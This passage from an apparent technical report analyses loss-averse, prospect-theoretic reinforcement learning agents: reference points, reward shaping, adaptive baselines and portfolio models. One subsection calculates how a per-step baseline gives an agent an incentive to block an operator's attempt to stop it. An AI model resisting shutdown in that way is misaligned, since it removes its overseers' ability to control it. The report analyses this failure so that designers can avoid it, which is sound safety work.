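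Many tasks have no sure payoff. The security level, which Baillon and colleagues call MaxMin, still works as a reference point in these tasks because every option has a worst outcome. Suppose one option pays 100 or 0 with equal probability, and another pays 75 with probability 0.25 and 25 otherwise. Their worst outcomes are 0 and 25, so x0 = 25. With α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and no probability weighting, the agent values the first option at about −2.0 and the second at about 2.6. It therefore chooses the second, which has a higher worst outcome but an average return 12.5 lower.

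In a task with many steps, a designer with a full model can compute this level by working backwards:

G_t(s) = max over a of min over s′ of [ r(s, a) + G_{t+1}(s′) ]

MaxMin is calculated like the floor, except that the agent picks the best action instead of the worst. In the earlier 100-step task, the floor is −19.9, but MaxMin is −10 if some policy is certain to avoid crashing. With −10 as the reference point, a crash counts as a loss, which λ magnifies.

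However, MaxMin ignores probabilities, so if every action carries even a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the guaranteed worst case drops to −19.9, the same as the floor, and loss aversion disappears. Baillon and colleagues could not tell whether MaxMin would describe people's choices equally well when the worst outcome is very unlikely, because the smallest probability in their experiment was 5%.

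MaxMin does not stop the agent from taking the rare-loss bet either. Refusing guarantees 0, so x0 = 0 and the agent accepts, as before. The table compares the benchmarks on both problems, with α = 0.6, λ = 2.5, no probability weighting and no added ordinary utility.

| Benchmark | Loss bandit | Bet on 1 with a 1% chance of −300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a baseline with a better option (a sure 0 in the bandit, a sure 1 beside the bet) | Gambles | Accepts |
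| Average of a baseline that plays safe | Sure −2 | Accepts |
| Average of a baseline that gambles | Sure −2 | Refuses |
| Each option's own average | Sure −2 | Accepts |
| Best sure payoff, or MaxMin | Sure −2 | Accepts |

The gambling baseline does best on the bet because its average of −2.01 is below the payoff from refusing. Refusing then counts as a gain of 2.01, and because the gain curve is steep at the start, that gain has more felt value than the extra 1 the bet usually pays. A reference point slightly below the best sure payoff has the same effect. Here, x0 = −0.14 is just low enough, but if losses are rarer and larger, the reference point must be further below the sure payoff.

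A person may not be cautious even when the reference point is a sure payoff. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, use the sure option as the reference point and ask people how they feel about it. People who feel good about it are frequently loss-averse, while people who feel bad about it are often "gain seeking", meaning that an improvement affects them more than an equal setback (λ below 1 in this report's terms). In the loss bandit with x0 = −2, an agent gambles if λ is below about 0.78. A designer who estimates λ from choices with pleasant sure options could therefore overestimate how cautious the person is when every option is bad.

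### References that are only partly fixed

The references so far have been either fixed in advance or derived from the agent's own choices. A real reference may combine the two, starting at a level someone else set and moving partway toward what the agent expects. The published version of De Giorgi and Post's *Loss Aversion with a State-Dependent Reference Point* (2011) models this with a penalty for moving the reference away from its initial level.

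He and Strub (2022), in *How Endogenization of the Reference Point Affects Loss Aversion*, study how such mixtures affect a loss-averse investor's choice of portfolio. They start with De Giorgi and Post's model and add two of their own. In one, the investor's optimal expectations determine the reference, and in the other the investor mentally updates it. In all three, the investor trades like someone with a completely fixed reference and lower loss aversion.

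A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose felt value is linear in gains and losses, with losses weighted by λ. The agent starts with reference r and can lower it at a penalty of κ per unit, where κ is between 1 and λ. If the return is D below r, keeping the reference gives a felt loss of λD, while lowering it to the return incurs a penalty of only κD, so the agent lowers it. If the return is above r, lowering the reference by one unit adds one unit of felt gain but incurs a penalty of κ, so the agent keeps r. The agent therefore has the same felt value as one whose reference stays at r and whose loss aversion is κ. As κ falls to 1, loss aversion disappears, which matches De Giorgi and Post's result for a freely chosen reference. The example omits the portfolio choice and the curvature of the value function, so it illustrates He and Strub's result without proving it.

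If the result carries over to trained agents, a partly adjustable reference would weaken the protection that loss aversion provides. In the loss bandit with x0 = −1.5, an agent with λ = 2.5 takes the sure −2. It switches to the gamble once its effective λ falls below about 1.59, even though the designer has not changed x0.

He and Strub conclude that an observer will find it difficult to separate a person's loss aversion from their reference point. A designer has an advantage over someone who only observes trades, because the designer can choose the test questions. In the earlier test, which adds c to every payoff in the loss bandit, only the upper limit of the gambling range depends on λ. It moves from x0 + 1.15 at λ = 2.5 to about x0 + 1.90 at λ = 1. At the lower limit every outcome is a loss, so λ cancels out. For an agent with α = 0.6 and no probability weighting, the designer can therefore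 infer the reference point from the lower limit, and then the effective loss aversion from the upper limit.

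## Should the reference apply to each step or to the whole episode?

In a task with many steps, a designer can apply the reference point to the total reward of the episode or to each reward as it arrives. The choice determines whether an early loss can make the agent gamble later. It can also affect whether the agent tries to prolong the episode or end it early.

### Two objectives

With an episode reference x0 and undistorted probabilities, the agent maximises the value of the summed reward, as in the earlier sections:

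E[ v(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

Here r₁ to r_H are the rewards at steps 1 to H. With a per-step reference b, the agent maximises the sum of the valued rewards:

E[ v(r₁) + v(r₂) + … + v(r_H) ]

where v now measures each reward from b. If v is a straight line and every episode has the same length, both objectives rank policies in the same order. The curve and the kink separate them. With both references at 0, α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, a loss of 2 followed by a gain of 2 has a felt value of 0 under the episode objective, because the total is 0. Under the per-step objective it has a felt value of −3.79 + 1.52, or −2.27.

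Suppose the agent has lost 2 on the first step. On the second and last step, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble with a 30% chance of +2 and a 70% chance of −1. The gamble averages −0.1.

| Reference | First reward | Felt value of sure 0 | Felt value of gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode, x0 = 0 | −2 | −3.79 | −3.38 | Gamble |
| Episode, x0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.30 | Sure 0 |
| Per step, b = 0 | −2 or 0 | 0 | −1.30 | Sure 0 |
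| Episode, x0 = −3 | −2 | 1 | 0.58 | Sure 0 |

The rows with an episode reference give the felt value of the total, and the per-step row gives the felt value of the second step alone. The per-step row omits the first loss because it adds −3.79 to both options and so doesn't affect the choice. The episode agent with x0 = 0 gambles because winning would bring its total back to zero. Moving x0 to −3, the lowest total possible here, removes that motive, as the floor result predicts.

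A per-step reference stops the agent from chasing past losses, but it does not stop gambling within a step. With b = 0, the agent takes the gamble every time it faces the loss bandit, which lowers its average return by 50 over 100 such bandits in a row. An agent with a whole-episode reference of x0 = 0 would refuse the gamble if it had already collected 10.

The per-step objective also makes the agent care about how a total is divided among steps, even when nothing is uncertain. With b = 0, three losses of 1 have a total felt value of −7.5 and a single loss of 4 has a felt value of −5.74, so the agent would rather lose 4 in one step than 3 over three steps. It also prefers three gains of 1 to a single gain of 5.

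For this reason, the floor result does not carry over to the total return. Suppose no reward can fall below b = 0. The agent can choose 0 and then 10 for sure, or a gamble with equal chances of giving 3 on both steps or 5 on both steps. The gamble's total averages only 8, but its felt value is 4.56, compared with 3.98 for the sure 10. The agent therefore takes the gamble because it spreads the rewards more evenly across the steps.

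### Why an episode reference requires memory

The per-step objective is easy to optimise because the value function only relabels the rewards. The highest felt value that the agent can still collect from state s at step t satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits a long problem into one step and the rest:

V_t(s) = max over a of E[ v(r) + V_{t+1}(s′) ]

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) sets out the standard conditions under which such an equation gives the best policy for a discounted sum of rewards. That policy depends only on the current state. Probability weighting within a step does not change this, because the weighted felt value of each action in each state is still a single number.

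No such equation in s and t alone holds for the episode objective. The felt value of the next reward depends on the total so far, as the two-step example showed. The remedy is to add the running total y to the state:

W_t(s, y) = max over a of E[ W_{t+1}(s′, y + r) ], with W_{H+1}(s, y) = v(y)

Lepel and Barakat cite Bäuerle and Rieder's result that an agent needs to remember nothing else if it does not distort probabilities. If the return is discounted, the agent also has to track how far the discount has progressed, as *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) notes.

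A designer can also turn the larger problem back into an ordinary one by giving the agent a reward of v(y + r) − v(y) at each step. These rewards add up to v(total) − v(0), so the best policy is the same as for the episode objective. In the two-step example with x0 = 0, the agent receives −3.79 for the first loss, then +3.79 if the gamble succeeds or −1.04 if it fails. The gamble's average reward is +0.41 and the safe option's is 0, so the agent gambles.

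Exponential utility is the only curved utility under which the total so far, y, does not change the order of the options. Because e^(−β(y + r)) equals e^(−βy) × e^(−βr), y multiplies the term for every option by the same factor. The power curve does not factor in this way.

Lepel and Barakat tested the difference in a two-step task. The first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent can choose a sure 1, an even chance of 3 or 0, or a sure 0. They trained one policy with the running total as an input and one without it, with 20 runs of each. The policy with the total did better under a utility that was neither linear nor exponential, but had no advantage under an exponential one.

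The task can be solved by hand. With α = 0.6, λ = 2.5, x0 = 0 and no probability weighting, the best policy with memory gambles after +1 and takes the sure 1 after −1, for a felt value of 0.82. The best policy without memory always takes the sure 1, for a felt value of 0.76. The agent with memory plays safe after −1 because the sure 1 is just enough to bring it back to zero. An agent that is behind gambles for resurrection only when no safe action can bring it back to its reference point.

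With probability weighting, even the exponential utility can require memory. Lepel and Barakat prove this with a task in which the first step gives 1 or 0 with equal probability and the second offers a sure 1 or an even chance of 2 or 0. Their weighting function again stresses the best 10% of outcomes. The best policy without memory gambles 40% of the time and has a CPT value of about 0.616. A policy that gambles 40% of the time after a 1 and never after a 0 reaches about 0.625. The weights depend on how each total ranks among the totals the policy could produce, so the best choice after one first reward depends on what the policy would do after the other.

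### Withholding the running total

A designer might hide the running total so that the agent cannot tell when it is behind. Suppose the first step of the earlier example gives −2 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the agent sees the same state in both cases. Its felt value is −3.79q if it always declines the gamble and −3.38q − 1.30(1 − q) if it always gambles, so declining is better when q is below about 0.76.

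Above that, the agent gambles in every episode, including those without an early loss. Hiding the total therefore protects against gambling when losses are uncommon, but makes gambling more widespread when they are common. It also works only if the agent's observations do not reveal the total. In some simulations, Lepel and Barakat gave the network several past states as input, and an agent may be able to estimate the total from those.

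Lepel and Barakat also found that policies that use no history performed well in their trading and robot-control simulations. The simulations were meant to show how the agent responds to the parameters, and they say that richer memory could improve the results. A designer therefore can't assume that a memoryless policy will perform much worse than one with memory, or that it will be safe.

### Applying the value function recursively

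A third objective lies between the other two. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, describe their objective as a sum of CPT values, one for the cost at each step. Their equations, however, apply CPT to the current cost plus the discounted value of what follows:

V(s) = CPT value of [ c(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′) ]

This recursion depends only on future outcomes, so a past loss cannot affect the next choice, and the agent in the two-step example would decline the gamble.

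The disadvantage is that the value function distorts the same reward again at every step. With γ = 1 and a reference of 0, a sure reward of 10 has a felt value of 3.98 when it arrives, but 2.29 one step earlier. A sure loss of 1 goes from −2.5 to −4.33, so a small loss feels worse the earlier it is evaluated. The risk measures in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's survey avoid this because they leave a sure amount unchanged. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, derive a Bellman equation for suitable measures applied at every step and prove that some optimal policies need no memory of past rewards. A designer could get closer to the behaviour of these measures by converting the felt value at each step back to its certainty equivalent.

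Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that their recursion converges to a single solution, but they assume a differentiable value function. The power curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, so it is not differentiable there and the result can fail. In a task with one state, no costs and γ = 0.95, the equation becomes V = (0.95V)^0.6 for non-negative V, which has two solutions, 0 and about 0.93.

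### How a per-step baseline changes the length of an episode

Putting b at or below the worst possible reward keeps every step in the gain region, just as a floor does for the whole return. But it also gives every step a felt value of at least zero, and most steps a positive one, so the agent gains by making the episode longer.

If v is a straight line with no loss aversion, an episode of T steps with return R has a total felt value of

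(r₁ − b) + … + (r_T − b) = R − bT

A negative b adds |b| to the reward for every step that the agent stays in the episode. When T is the same for every policy, the total added is constant and changes nothing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states more precisely that adding a constant to every reward is harmless if, from each state, all possible continuations have the same length. Otherwise it can change which policies are optimal.

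An agent has to reach a goal five steps away. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. The table shows the felt value of walking straight to the goal and of wandering until time runs out, with α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5.

| Per-step reference b | One step | Goal in 5 steps | Wander for 100 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | −12.5 | −250 | Goal |
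| −0.5 | −1.65 | −8.2 | −165 | Goal |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| −2 | 1.00 | 5 | 100 | Wander |
| −5 | 2.30 | 11.5 | 230 | Wander |

The reward for each step is meant to make the agent hurry, but once b drops below −1, it makes the agent avoid the goal.

A bonus for reaching the goal does not solve the problem if the return is undiscounted, because the agent can wander for 95 steps and then walk to the goal. With discounting, waiting makes the bonus worth less, so a large enough bonus works. For b = −2 and γ = 0.99, the felt value of the bonus must exceed 100, the discounted value of staying forever. With α = 0.6, this requires a reward of about 2,150. If felt value were linear in reward, any reward above 98 would be enough.

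In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations, and its reward comes from a neural network that judges how closely it resembles the demonstrator. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose rewards were always positive ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, where an episode can end in several ways, they produced shorter episodes but a lower success rate than neutral rewards did. A per-step reference that is too high could cause the same failure, because every step is then a loss and the agent gains by ending the episode however it can.

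The safe range between these failures can be small. *ProRL* (2026) trains a system that recommends a sequence of items, and positive step rewards led it to produce sequences of the maximum length, about 10. One experiment tried six fixed offsets from 0 to −1.0 on a single type of reward, and very few worked. *ProRL* instead subtracts an estimate of the average step reward. In the goal example, too, the reference must be at least −1, the ordinary reward, or the agent has a reason to wander. This rules out a per-step floor unless −1 is also the worst reward.

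A designer can use two tasks from *DERAIL* (2020) to check for both failures before training anything larger. In each task, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task, where the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, where it should leave. An agent with b = −2 would stay in both tasks, and one with b = 2 would leave both.

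### Which changes to the reward are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a general rule for adding to a reward without changing the best policy. The addition for a move from state s to state s′ should have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. Unless one makes further assumptions about the task, any other addition may change the best policy.

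The rule works because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the potentials in between cancel. After n steps, the discounted additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. The agent cannot change s₀, but it may be able to choose where the episode ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the γⁿΦ(sₙ) term can therefore alter the best policy in episodic tasks. Setting the potential of every end state to zero removes this term.

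A constant c added to every step almost fits this form. If Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state, F equals c on every step. But an end state must have a potential of zero, so the final step has to add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent would receive 100 on leaving, which equals the discounted total of receiving 1 on every step forever. Subtracting a negative baseline from each step without adding this final reward gives the agent a reason to stay.

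Ng and colleagues' theorem covers a baseline only when the value function v is a straight line, since a curved v changes large and small rewards by different amounts. A related remedy works for any increasing v. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding endless steps with a reward of 0 after each episode ends. If there is a time limit, the designer can fill the remaining steps with rewards of 0.

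The designer must also apply the value function to these added steps. In the goal example with b = −2, a reward of 0 has a felt value of 2^0.6, or about 1.52, while a step of walking has a felt value of 1. Reaching the goal in five steps and then resting for 95 has a felt value of about 149, against 100 for wandering, so the agent hurries to the goal again. If the program gives the added steps a felt value of 0, the agent still wanders.

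### An agent that can affect whether it is stopped

The same arithmetic applies when a person can end the episode. Suppose a task lasts up to 100 steps, ordinary steps give 0 and the worst possible reward is −1, so the designer sets b = −1. Every ordinary step then has a felt value of 1. On the tenth step, an operator tries to stop the agent, which can allow the stop or spend the step blocking it for a reward of −1. The agent's total felt value is 10 if it allows the stop and 99 if it blocks the stop and continues to step 100.

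The agent blocks the operator even though this lowers its true return from 0 to −1. With b = 0, it would allow the stop, because blocking would have a felt value of −2.5 and the later steps would add nothing. The example is a calculation rather than an experiment, and a trained agent would block the stop only if it had learned that it could. The incentive comes entirely from the baseline, so a designer reading the original rewards would not find it.

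### A constant subtracted once per episode

An episode reference does not create this incentive, because the designer subtracts x0 only once, however many steps the episode lasts. In the goal example, the agent chooses between returns of −5 and −100. Because v increases with the return, the agent walks to the goal whatever the value of x0. In the stopping example, with a floor of x0 = −100, allowing the stop has a felt value of 15.85 and blocking it has a felt value of 15.75, so the agent allows it.

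An episode reference gives the agent no new motive to stay, but it does not remove any motive the task already contains. If each step of useful work earns a reward of +1, an agent with an episode reference gains by blocking the operator, just as an ordinary return-maximiser does.

A designer can also reintroduce the problem by calculating x0 from the number of steps T the agent actually takes. With x0 = −2T, the distance from the reference is R + 2T, which equals T in the goal example, so the agent wanders as before. The calculation has to use the maximum episode length H, which the agent cannot change.

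Reward additions that Ng and colleagues' rule allows can also shift an episode reference. When every end state has zero potential, they change the return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This does not change a return-maximiser's behaviour, but for a prospect-theoretic agent it is equivalent to moving the reference point from x0 to x0 + Φ(s₀). In the two-step example with x0 = −3, a starting potential of 3 moves the effective reference to 0, and the agent takes the gamble it had declined. If episodes begin in different states, their effective references can differ. The designer can prevent the shift by subtracting Φ(s₀) from x0 at the start of each episode, or by calculating the felt value from the original rewards.

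## What happens when the reference point adapts to past rewards?

A per-step reference point keeps an agent from gambling to escape losses only while the point stays where the designer set it. In many models of human choice, the reference point moves toward whatever the person has recently received. An agent built on such a model can treat a reward as a loss after treating the same reward as a gain a hundred steps earlier.

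### The moving-average rule

The usual rule is an exponential moving average. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use it for simulated people who play repeated two-player games. After each step the reference becomes

b_{t+1} = η b_t + (1 − η) r_t

where b_t is the reference at step t and r_t is the reward on that step. Here η is the share of the old reference that survives a step, not the exponent of the weighting function. Waldner and colleagues set η = 0.95 and start the reference at 0, so each step closes 5% of the gap between the reference and the latest reward.

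When the reference point adapts to past rewards, its starting value soon stops mattering. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, two players who betray each other get −2 each per round. A player who got −2 every round would have a reference point of about −1.9 after 58 rounds, and the runs last 50,000 rounds. Adaptation helps an agent in a poor environment because the agent stops counting −2 as a loss. But it also undoes a designer's attempt to keep rewards above the reference point.

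### Why an added constant fades

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to every reward to lift the agent into the gain region. Let b_t be the reference under the original rewards, b′_t the reference under the raised ones, and D_t the difference between them. Both start at the same value, so D_0 = 0, and subtracting one update from the other gives

D_{t+1} = η D_t + (1 − η)c

The solution is D_t = c(1 − η^t). It holds at t = 0, and if it holds at step t, then

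D_{t+1} = ηc(1 − η^t) + (1 − η)c = c(1 − η^{t+1})

so it holds at every later step. The raised reward r_t + c therefore exceeds its reference by

(r_t − b_t) + cη^t

The designer's cushion c shrinks to cη^t after t steps. With η = 0.95, half of it is gone after about 14 steps and 95% after about 58. The effect of starting the reference lower fades at the same rate, because the starting value's contribution is also multiplied by η at each step.

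A larger cushion lasts only a little longer. Suppose an agent with α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5 faces the loss bandit (a sure −2, or −5 or 0 with equal odds) after a series of steps that originally paid 0. With c = 5, it takes the sure arm after up to 28 such steps. After 29, the cushion has fallen below the level of about 1.15 at which the agent prefers the sure arm, so it gambles. Doubling c to 10 delays the switch by 14 steps.

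To keep a cushion forever, the designer would have to keep raising the rewards. If they rise by g per step, the reference trails them by g/(1 − η), or 20g. A permanent cushion of 1.2 therefore requires the reward to rise by 0.06 every step, which makes it 600 higher after 10,000 steps.

No choice of starting point or constant can keep such an agent in the gain region. Rearranging the rule gives b_{t+1} − b_t = (1 − η)(r_t − b_t), and adding this up over T steps gives

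Σ (r_t − b_t) = (b_T − b_0)/(1 − η)

If all rewards lie in a range of width W and the reference starts inside it, the right-hand side is at most 20W however long the agent runs. The average difference between reward and reference therefore tends to zero, so gains and losses balance. An agent whose rewards keep varying must have some losses, as it would if the reference were its expected return.

### Gambling after a fall in reward

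Suppose an agent has received a reward of 10 on every step for a long time, so its reference point is close to 10. It must now choose between a sure 4 and a gamble with a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of 0. The gamble averages 3. The table gives the felt values for several reference points, with α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and no probability weighting.

| Reference b | Sure 4 | 30% chance of 10 | Choice |
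|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 1.19 | Sure 4 |
| 5 | −2.50 | −3.81 | Sure 4 |
| 7 | −4.83 | −5.04 | Sure 4 |
| 8 | −5.74 | −5.64 | Gamble |
| 10 | −7.33 | −6.97 | Gamble |
| 12 | −8.71 | −8.91 | Sure 4 |

The agent takes the guaranteed reward of 4 when its reference point is a floor of 0, but it gambles when the reference point has adapted to past rewards, because winning would return it to the reward level it is used to. It gambles at any reference point between about 7.63 and 10.6.

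The agent eventually stops gambling if the low rewards last. When it receives 4 on every step, its reference after n steps is 4 + 6 × 0.95^n. After ten steps the reference is 7.59, and the agent takes the sure 4. If it faces the same choice on every step and keeps gambling, six zeros in a row lower the reference enough for the agent to stop, but each win raises the reference back toward 10.

A designer can easily miss this in testing. An agent that starts at b = 0 and earns 10 a step will take the sure 4 in any test during the first 28 steps but will gamble from the 29th, so the test has to come after a long run of good rewards.

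### How people adapt

People's reference points also move, but they move up and down at different speeds. *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2006) starts with an investor who buys a share at $30 and sees it fall to $20, after which it is equally likely to rise or fall by $5. Suppose her value function has curvature α = 0.6 and loss aversion λ = 2.5. If her reference point is still $30, she holds the share, because holding has a felt value of −9.63 and selling −9.95. If it has moved to $20, she sells, because holding has a felt value of −1.97 and selling 0.

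In one study of how far the reference point moves, finance students were told that a share bought at $30 had risen to $36 a month later. They then named the price today that would make them as happy as the rise had. The average answer was $40.24, which implies that the reference point had moved up by $4.24. A second group was told that the share had fallen to $24, and their answers implied a downward move of only $2.51. Selling the share and buying it back at the same price increased these moves to $5.84 and $3.07. The method assumes that the value curve keeps its shape. The questions were also hypothetical, but adaptation was again faster after gains in a version with real payoffs.

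This asymmetry pushes the reference above the average reward. Suppose an agent's reference moves 71% of the way to the new reward after a gain and 42% after a loss, the proportions in the students' answers. If its rewards are 10 or 0 with equal probability, its reference averages about 6.3, while its rewards average 5. A designer who fits an agent to human data may therefore give it a reference that rises quickly and falls slowly, which prolongs the gambling after rewards drop. He and Yang (2019) built a trading model around the same asymmetry in *Realization utility with adaptive reference points*.

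### What the portfolio models find

Economists have studied moving reference points mainly in investors, who divide their money between a risky and a safe asset. *Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2015) derives how much stock a loss-averse investor should hold when earlier gains and losses shift the reference point. The best holding follows a lopsided V-shape, smallest when earlier results leave the investor near the reference point and larger after bigger gains or losses. The slope of each arm depends on how far the reference point moves after an outcome.

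A small example produces the same shape. Suppose felt value is linear, losses weigh 2.5 times as much as gains, and each unit staked returns a profit of 1.2 or loses 1 with equal odds. At the reference, the investor stakes nothing, because the average gain per unit staked is 0.6 and the average felt loss is 1.25. An investor who is 10 ahead stakes 10, since a loss of that size only uses up earlier gains. An investor who is 10 behind stakes 10/1.2, or about 8.3, just enough for a win to return them to the reference.

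Adaptation makes the stake grow more slowly with the size of a gain or loss because it shrinks the investor's distance from the reference point. If the investor adapts in the same proportions as the students, a gain of 10 leaves them 2.9 ahead, so the stake falls to 2.9. A loss of 10 leaves them 5.8 behind, with a stake of about 4.8. The investor therefore bets more after losing than after winning, whereas without adaptation they bet more after winning.

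Shi and colleagues use their model to explain three habits of real traders. The house-money effect is the tendency to take more risk after a gain, the break-even effect is the tendency to take a risk that could recover a loss, and the disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning shares early and hold losing ones. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) find in *Multi-period portfolio choice under loss aversion with dynamic reference point* that the holding is still a piecewise linear function of the distance from the reference when returns are correlated over time. The slopes then depend on past returns, instead of being constant as in a simpler model like the example above.

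van Bilsen, Laeven and Nijman (2019), in *Consumption and Portfolio Choice under Loss Aversion and Endogenous Updating*, study someone who works from 25 to 65, lives to 85 and judges each year's spending against a reference. In their main case, the reference moves toward current spending at a rate of 30% of the gap per year. This is the moving-average rule in continuous time, with η of about 0.74 for a year. The safe asset earns 1%, and the stock earns 4 points more, with a volatility of 20%.

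After ordinary returns, this investor's spending is at or slightly above the reference, and the investor holds very little stock to avoid falling below it. After good returns there is room for losses, so the investor holds more. After bad returns the investor typically also holds more, to improve the chance of getting back above the reference.

Van Bilsen and colleagues solve the model with both a concave and a convex loss curve, and the large holding after bad returns comes from the concave version. With a convex curve, the investor follows what they call a gambling policy. Spending stays above the reference in ordinary and good times, and drops straight to the lowest permitted level in bad times. The investor then puts a relatively large share of wealth in the safe asset to pay for that minimum. The model needs this minimum because a convex loss curve would otherwise leave the problem with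 no finite best value.

*Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with loss aversion*, which also uses an S-shaped curve and a moving reference point, finds that in bad times the investor shifts more aggressively toward stocks while spending falls to a subsistence level. The models predict the same abrupt drop in spending but differ on how a convex loss curve affects the portfolio afterwards.

The portfolio models show that distance from a moving reference drives risk-taking, but they are weaker evidence about gambling than they seem, because they do not measure how much average return an agent would give up to take more risk. In the model of van Bilsen and colleagues, the stock has the higher average return, so an investor gives up none by holding more of it. An agent that chooses the 30% chance of 10 over a sure 4 gives up 1 on average.

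### What changes when the agent foresees the update

The agent in the example above treated its reference as fixed while it chose. An agent that looks ahead also accounts for how today's reward will move tomorrow's reference. Suppose the agent will receive a sure 4 on each of the next ten steps, whatever it chooses now. The table shows the felt value of the gamble minus that of the sure 4, so negative numbers favour the sure 4.

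| Reference now | This step only | This step and the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | −0.96 |
| 7 | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| 10 | +0.36 | +0.70 |

Foresight makes the gamble more attractive in every row, and at a reference of 7 it leads the agent to choose it. The gamble pays 1 less on average, so it leaves the reference slightly lower, and the agent then values each later reward of 4 slightly more.

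If the value function is a straight line with no loss aversion, the sum derived earlier shows that the total felt value depends only on where the reference point ends up. A reward with n steps still to come counts η^n times as much as a reward on the last step, so with 58 steps to come it counts about 5% as much.

Loss aversion can give an early reward a negative total value. Suppose α = 0.6, λ = 2.5, the reference is 0, and all later rewards will be 0. If the agent accepts a free bonus of 1, it gets a felt value of 1, but the reference rises to 0.05, so the next reward of 0 has a felt value of −0.41. After three steps the losses add up to 1.21, which exceeds the felt value of the bonus, so a foresighted agent with at least three steps left refuses it.

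An agent whose reference point adapts to past rewards may give up a reward it already has. If an agent used to 10 a step takes 0 once, it has a felt loss of 9.95 and its reference drops to 9.5. Every later 10 then counts as a small gain, and after 20 steps those gains have made up for the loss. These figures are calculated from the rule, and no experiment here confirms that a trained agent learns to do this. But a training method that maximises the sum of felt values over an episode would reward this behaviour, because earlier rewards set the later references. The agents of Waldner and colleagues have no such incentive, since they learn the ordinary value of each action and apply prospect theory only when they choose.

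The investor of van Bilsen and colleagues looks ahead and manages its future reference point. After a 10% fall in wealth at age 45, an investor of middling wealth cuts current spending by much less than 10% and expects to cut spending after age 68 by more than 10%. By then the reference will have fallen, so the same cut will hurt less. After a rise in wealth, the investor saves part of the gain instead of raising spending fully. This investor typically holds more stock than one whose reference is constant. To make the two investors comparable, van Bilsen and colleagues raised loss aversion from 2 to 5 and lowered the exponent for gains from 0.4 to 0.2, which kept the median risk aversion at age 50 the same.

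Foresight has the opposite effect in another model. Strub and Li's *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point* (2020) compares loss-averse investors who foresee the update with investors who do not. It covers five strategies, according to a summary from Strub's university, SUSTech (*Moris Simon Strub's paper published by Operations Research*, 2020). One is a plan fixed at the start. In the other four, investors plan with or without foresight, and the reference point updates either recursively (each reference comes from the one before) or non-recursively.

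When the investors trade often, four of the five soon move everything into the safe asset. Only the investor who does not foresee the update, and whose reference point updates non-recursively, keeps investing in the risky one. Strub and Li conclude that only this investor realistically describes people. For a designer who wants a cautious agent, the result suggests that foresight does no harm. It does not show that foresight causes the caution, because an investor without foresight also stops investing in the risky asset when the reference point updates recursively.

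Frequent resets alone may explain much of the caution. A loss-averse investor whose value function is a straight line on each side of the reference point holds a stock only if its average gain is more than λ times its average loss. For a stock with normally distributed returns and the premium and volatility that van Bilsen and colleagues use, the average gain is about 3% larger than the average loss over one day, about 65% larger over a year, and about three times as large over five years. With λ = 2.25, an investor whose reference resets to current wealth every day or every year refuses the stock, while one whose reference resets every five years holds it. An adaptive reference can therefore make an agent refuse good gambles when its rewards are steady and accept bad ones after a fall.

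### Plans that the agent does not keep

An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and later, with no new information, prefers something else. An agent that does not foresee that its reference point will adapt does this regularly. With a reference point of 10, it plans to take the 30% chance of 10 over the sure 4 whenever the choice comes up, but after earning 4 on each of the next ten steps, it takes the sure 4. An agent with a reference point of 0 plans to take the sure 4, but gambles after earning 10 a step for a while.

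*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) points out that cumulative prospect theory is time-inconsistent because of probability distortion, even when the reference point is fixed at the starting state. The distortion makes the agent give the same event different weights at different times.

For example, suppose x0 = 0 and the agent has a 50% chance of reaching a choice between a sure 1 and a 2% chance of 15. Before it knows whether it will reach the choice, planning to take the sure 1 gives it a 50% chance of 1, and planning to gamble gives it a 1% chance of 15. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters for gains (α = 0.88 and a weighting exponent of 0.61), the safe plan is worth 0.42 and the gamble 0.60, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches the choice, the sure 1 is worth 1 and the gamble 0.88, so it abandons that plan. The true chance of the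 prize has doubled, from 1% to 2%, but its weight has risen by less than half, from 0.055 to 0.081. A designer who wants an agent to follow its earlier plans therefore needs undistorted probabilities as well as a fixed reference point.

### Stopping the drift

The table compares four updating rules the designer could use, for an agent without foresight that chooses between a sure 4 and a 30% chance of 10. In one reward history, the agent starts with a reference point of 0 and earns 10 a step for 100 steps. In the other, it starts with a reference point of 10 and earns 4 a step.

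| Rule | After 100 steps at 10 | After 100 steps at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | b = 9.94, gambles | b = 4.04, sure 4 |
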